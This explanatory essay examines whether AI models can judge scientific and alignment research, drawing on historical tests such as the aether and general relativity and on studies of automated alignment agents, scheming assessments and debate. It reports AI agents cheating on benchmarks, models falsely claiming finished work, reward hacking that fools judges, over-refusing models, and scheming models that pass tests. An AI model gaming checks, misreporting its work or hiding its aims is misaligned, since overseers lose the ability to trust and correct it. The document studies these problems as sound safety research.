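Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder version, quoted by Levine and colleagues. He asks whether a model trained on everything up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. General relativity explains gravity as the curving of space and time by matter.

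One objection to this test is that the written record up to 1911 may not have contained the data or the axioms that general relativity needs. It did contain some of the data. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference. But they did not measure the bending of starlight by the sun until 1919.

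Physicists sometimes develop new ideas without waiting for data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examines eight concepts behind modern particle physics and finds that measurements forced only two of them. Physicists proposed the charm quark, for example, because it would cancel out reactions that the theory otherwise predicted. Einstein had a similar reason to look for a new theory of gravity, since Newton's gravity acts instantly but under special relativity nothing can travel faster than light.

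The objection is stronger for the axioms. By 1907 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. But no text before 1911 stated that the laws of physics should keep the same form in every system of coordinates, or that matter curves space and time. Einstein adopted the first of these principles, gave it up in 1913, and returned to it in 1915. A model would have to try such principles and decide which to keep, which takes judgement as well as reading. The language of the corpus also matters, because most of the relevant papers were in German, French or Italian, while Talkie and TypewriterLM learned mainly from English.

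A failure would therefore be hard to interpret, and a success would be impressive only if the model chose the theory itself. If it wrote 10,000 theories and a modern physicist picked out general relativity, the physicist would have done the judging. A fairer test would have the judge model choose the best theory from among general relativity and its rivals from the same years. One rival, published by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström in 1913, predicted that Mercury's orbit would turn the wrong way, so a good judge with only the data of 1911 would have had a reason to reject it.

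### What a judge learns from the aether

Suppose a developer did build a clean and capable model from everything published before 1905, and asked it whether the aether exists. Nineteenth-century physicists believed in this medium because they thought waves of light, like waves of sound, must travel through something. The earth moves around the sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so if the aether existed, light should take slightly different times to travel along that motion and across it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the difference and found less than a twentieth of the effect they expected.

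Hendrik Lorentz kept the aether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink along their direction of motion by the factor

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{v^2}{c^2}}$$

where $v$ is their speed and $c$ is the speed of light. At 30 kilometres a second this is a shrinkage of five parts in a billion, or about 6 centimetres across the whole earth, and it is just enough to hide the effect. Einstein derived the same factor in 1905 without any aether, by assuming that everyone moving at a steady speed measures the same speed of light.

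Old text would contain both the evidence and the consensus. It could include Michelson and Morley's result, which counted against the usual picture of the aether, and thousands of pages by physicists who took the aether for granted. Pretraining gives the model no extra reward for noticing the conflict.

Suppose that after the words "the existence of the aether is", 95% of writers put "certain" and 5% put "doubtful". A model that matches those percentages has an average penalty of 0.20. A model that gives each word 50%, because it rates the evidence as evenly balanced, has an average penalty of 0.69. Training would therefore push the second model towards the first. The error is systematic, so adding more books from the same period would only make the model more certain. Removing all text that leaked in from later periods would not help either, because the consensus appears in the period's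 own writing.

A good score on *Chronologic* means that a model represents the past faithfully, which is what Underwood and colleagues wanted. For a historian, a model whose answers assume the aether exists is working as it should, but the same answers are a fault in a model meant to judge scientific claims.

### Using reversals as labels

Developers could use later findings to correct a model trained only on old text. They could collect claims that scientists accepted at some date, have a model trained only on text from before that date estimate the chance that each would later be overturned, and reward estimates that match the later verdicts. If the date were 1905, for example, the model would be rewarded for doubting the aether, which would require giving the Michelson–Morley result more weight than the number of authors who accepted it.

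The collection would have to include claims that survived, and $J$ would be a better score than accuracy. If most of the claims survived, a model that always agreed with the consensus would be highly accurate, but its $J$ would be zero because it would flag false claims no more often than true ones.

Each label based on later knowledge deliberately leaks some of that knowledge to the model. Once a model has been rewarded for doubting the aether, its views on the aether and on closely related claims, such as Lorentz's contraction hypothesis, are no longer evidence of judgement. The developer would have to test it on other fields. Choosing the claims can also leak information, since a person today would be unlikely to ask about the aether without knowing that physicists later rejected it. Having a program extract claims from the old text at random would be safer.

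The labels also depend on when someone collects them. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. A label collected in 1940 would have rewarded a model for rejecting it too. Even the verdict on the aether is partly a matter of judgement. Henri Poincaré corrected Lorentz's equations in 1905, and the corrected equations predicted the same measurements as Einstein's theory. Physicists dropped the aether because they no longer needed it.

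Reversals as large as the rejection of the aether are far too rare to train a model on, but the training text doesn't have to end a century ago. Luo and colleagues cite several families of models, built mainly for financial research, with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. A model whose training text ends in 2010 could judge psychology findings that other laboratories later tried to repeat. The labels would come from those new experiments instead of a change in opinion, and a few hundred already exist. The largest model in the cited families has only 4 billion parameters, so a developer would probably have to train a bigger one first.

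## Judging proposals for making AI safe

If a judge wrongly approves a proposal for making AI safe, the mistake may do harm before anyone can correct it. By contrast, physicists believed in the aether for decades without hurting anyone, and later experiments corrected them. Suppose a developer tests a new training method, concludes that it stops a model from deceiving people, and lets the model run the company's computers unsupervised. If the conclusion is wrong, the damage may be the first clear evidence of the mistake. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, contrasts this with research on making models more capable, where a bad judgement wastes a training run and the researchers try again.

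Alignment research is the study of how to get AI systems to do what their developers intend. Carlsmith wants AI agents to do much of it, because human researchers are few and slow and may not keep up with the models they study. These agents, and any model that judges their results, need a training signal.

### Three kinds of research and two ways to check it

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work has a number to improve, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In ordinary empirical science, people ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits the data, but further experiments can correct their answers. He puts mathematics in the same group because its methods of checking are so strong. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can only think and argue, and must reach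 a verdict before any result arrives. Relativity counts as ordinary science, however original Einstein's thinking was, because experiments can test it.

Alignment research includes all three kinds of work. Reducing how often a model agrees with a user's mistakes means improving a measurable number. Finding out why a model trained to write insecure code also starts to misbehave on other tasks is ordinary science. Deciding whether the available evidence justifies releasing a new model is largely conceptual.

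Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process behind it. Someone can check a string theory textbook by working through the physics, or by asking who wrote and reviewed it. Most judgements mix the two. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because few suspects could invent such an alibi. It would therefore be weaker evidence if it came from a far cleverer suspect.

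Ratings and proof checkers evaluate outputs. When people can't judge an AI system's output, they can study the process that produced it, by testing how the system behaves on tasks they can judge or by examining its internal computations. This fails if the system is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective), because it could behave well on the tasks that people can check.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

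Anthropic has tested automated alignment research where it is easiest to measure. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) described agents that tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The ten were agreeing with users' false beliefs, complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks), obeying instructions hidden in documents (prompt injection), seeking power, deception, unsupported claims, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

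Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, wrote up a method before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks. For each one it calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

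If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, the method has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so uneven progress lowers it. For example, closing 80%, 20% and 20% of three gaps gives 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 40%. A method scores zero overall if even one benchmark doesn't improve.

The program disqualified methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, school mathematics or the ability to follow instructions. This check was fairly loose because it could miss a drop of around 10 points. For all ten failures, the winning method made instruction-following worse, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

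Each failure had one more benchmark that the agents never saw. On these, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always did better in audits with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. These are good results because the agents had not optimised for any of the tests.

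The benchmark score only roughly predicted the audit results, though. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. The method in the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4, and the winner lowered it to 5.7. One of the lowest-ranked methods had slightly improved the benchmark score but scored 8.1 in the audit, worse than no training. For prompt injection, the middle method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for only two failures, with four methods each, but in both cases the middle method reduced the failure about as much as the winner did.

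A program can compute benchmark scores, but people have to decide which scores together amount to safer behaviour, and that choice mattered a great deal. When one team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but only 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse. Optimising a single jailbreak benchmark also rewarded models for refusing everything. An extra check for excessive refusals caught this, and one of the rejected models answered only about 6% of harmless requests.

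### Agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had published on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours per idea. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

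They do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing a score, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods. Suppose every method, human or AI, really closed 10% of the gap, and measurement error had a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 150 methods would typically appear to close about 18%, and the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, about 13%, so luck alone would put the agents ahead.

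In another, fairer experiment, 30 runs began from a human idea and could then improve on it, while 30 others chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the human ideas added little, at least for well-studied failures where the agents had already read the literature. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine them.

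A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods. In most cases the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, and one such rerun reached the top three. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Like the agents, the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that the agents would not have recognised as cheating.

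The most realistic test had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and brought its alignment score to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But this time Sonnet was optimising the same Petri score used to judge the result, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

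### From proxies to a safety verdict

Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to research that people find hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about such research. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align and test the next, starting from agents that are not scheming. At every step, somebody has to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation isn't scheming either. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

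They start from the fact that nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to use proxies instead, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and signals from inside the network. Inferring real behaviour from these proxies is a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, and people tend to err in the same direction when they do it. Work that looks routine also involves smaller judgements of this kind. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

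Human approval is a poor training signal because training on it leaves in place the errors that reviewers miss. Wen and colleagues tried to show this with questions about stories and with programming tasks. AI agents doing research may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to check for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to read carefully.

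In most sciences, later work would expose many of these errors, but in AI safety an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before that happens. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to make these judgements reliably before anyone depends on them, and that training directly on human feedback won't achieve this.

The argument is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning than on observed failures. As evidence of unreliable work, Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. These figures show that models take shortcuts when they can't do what they have been asked. But the testers caught these cases, so the figures are little help in estimating how many errors go unnoticed.

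### Ten studies with one assumption

Even if every study is sound, combining their results can lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each find evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose reviewers initially think there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies then find no sign of it. Every study assumes that the model can't tell a test from real use, and the reviewers think there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false. If the assumption is true, a safe model passes each study 90% of the time and a scheming model 30% of the time. If it is false, a scheming model behaves well during tests and also passes 90% of the time.

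Taken alone, one study is modest evidence. A scheming model passes it 36% of the time overall, or 0.4 times as often as a safe one. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds of scheming by 0.4, from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 9%. If each of the $n$ studies had a different assumption with its own separate 10% risk, the reviewers could multiply by 0.4 once for every study. With a single shared assumption, they must instead multiply the original odds by

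$$0.9 \times \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^n + 0.1$$

If the assumption is true, a scheming model is a third as likely as a safe one to pass each study, which gives the first term. If the assumption is false, both are equally likely to pass all the studies, which gives the 0.1.

| Studies passed | Chance of scheming, separate assumptions | Chance of scheming, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
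| 2 | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.26% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0026% | 2.4% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 2.4% |

Reviewers who treated the ten studies as independent would put the risk at about 1 in 38,000, when it is about 1 in 41. Ninety more studies that rely on the same assumption would barely change the correct figure. One more study with a different assumption, just as likely to be false, would lower the risk to about 1 in 100.

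Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be especially prone to this, because copies of an agent share the same weights and training. Language-model judges do make strongly correlated errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked the same judge repeatedly about the same pairs of answers and measured how much its errors coincided, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). On one benchmark, the result was 0.94 to 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for those from the MiniMax family.

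Under the statistical model that Yang and colleagues found to fit their data, extra votes barely improve accuracy when the correlation is 0.7. If each judge is right 80% of the time, the majority of five votes would be right about 81% of the time, compared with 94% if the errors were independent. Mixing judges from different companies did not make their errors independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small judge models, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. These judges assessed short answers, not safety research, but the results suggest that agreement among ten agents should not be counted as ten independent opinions.

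### Is safety research harder to check than biology?

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks a lot of alignment research is ordinary empirical science, which people have a good record of judging. In some ways it is easier to check than biology. Researchers can inspect and alter any part of a model, and they can repeat experiments faster. The hypothetical mouse study took eight weeks, while Chen and colleagues' agents trained a model in half an hour. Companies also want AI systems to do research in biology and other sciences, so they have a commercial reason to find ways to evaluate it. Carlsmith warns that those methods could come too late, and that mistakes in other fields usually do less harm than mistakes in alignment.

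Carlsmith's immediate goal is also fairly modest. He wants AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and he is cautiously optimistic that building them will mostly take empirical work. Those systems could then run experiments on how to judge conceptual research. For example, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. He is much less confident about judging conceptual research by thought and argument alone, since experts in conceptual fields often disagree for generations.

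Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are easy to catch. In the example of the ten studies, Carlsmith could be right about every study and the reviewers could still be wrong about the overall risk. Experiments could help here too, by testing directly whether the model recognises when it is being tested, but someone first has to notice that all ten studies depend on this.

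### Training on easier tasks

If people can't judge the hardest tasks, a developer could train a model on easier ones and hope that the skill carries over. Carlsmith suggests first checking whether it carries over between tasks that people can judge. If people can judge physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, the developer can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If the model does well on level 2, that is some evidence that it will also do well on level 3.

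Evidence is mixed on whether training at one level of difficulty helps at another. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports only limited transfer between easy and hard tasks in language models, in either direction. It also cites an earlier finding, encouraging for training judges, that reward models trained on easy examples can do well on harder ones even where the models that produce the answers may not.

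A change in the kind of task may be a bigger obstacle than an increase in difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), nearly every training method that used only easy problems improved a model's performance on harder problems of the same form. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, performance barely changed or got worse, although a two-stage training plan helped considerably.

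Judging safety seems to require a model to carry a skill over to a different kind of task. Bowkis and colleagues consider a model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests and must then design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. If those tests don't measure honesty well, the model will learn to predict the results of bad tests. And if people can't judge the new experiment, they can't find out whether the skill carried over. Models already write well, but this offers little reassurance, because people can judge writing and so provide a reliable training signal for it.

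Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their methods also worked on larger models that had the same measurable failures, but methods developed on one benchmark often did not work on other benchmarks for the same failure.

### Breaking the question into parts

The other approach is to improve the human judgement. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not evaluate without help. One such method divides a hard question into easier ones, has people or models answer those, and combines the answers.

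Reviewers could ask whether each of the ten studies followed its stated method, whether the studies share an assumption, and how likely that assumption is to be false. The first two questions are manageable, but the last is still hard, and the verdict depends heavily on it. The risk of scheming after ten passes is 0.25% if the assumption has a 1% chance of being false, and 7% if it has a 30% chance. Bowkis and colleagues therefore expect some of the smaller questions to remain fuzzy, and add that existing methods have no good way to combine answers whose uncertainties are correlated. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

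Carlsmith has a similar doubt about very hard subjects. He thinks a large team of ordinary online workers would struggle to evaluate new string theory research, no matter how finely the task was divided.

### Letting two models argue

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. This could help with the ten studies, because the system arguing that the model is unsafe would have a reason to point out the shared assumption.

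*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people, who chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, groups with weighted votes reached 65.3% accuracy.

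The improvement is real but small in absolute terms, since guessing would score 50%. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, so the debates were partly correcting misconceptions. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance.

Debate can also supply the reward during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems. A weaker, fixed Gemini model judged each answer eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that saw the answer and argued against it. If the solver earned 0.75, the critic earned 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers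 only to measure the results.

Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

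Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. They think debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. But a short limit can also stop an honest critic from explaining a complicated flaw, and a flaw in a safety assessment could easily take more than 150 words to explain.

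*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when a critic helps a judge, using programming and logic puzzles. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, and accepting wrong answers is the more dangerous kind of error in a training signal. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. A single round of criticism worked about as well as a longer exchange.

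Elasky and colleagues leave open whether this carries over to fuzzy tasks. A judge can run a program to check a claimed bug, but it has no such test for the claim that an assumption is 10% likely to be false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can also mislead a judge with true statements by choosing how to frame the evidence.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing them on questions that experts can answer but non-experts can't, particularly questions that require combining correlated evidence. Carro and colleagues' experiment had non-expert judges and known answers, but each judge assessed only one claim at a time.
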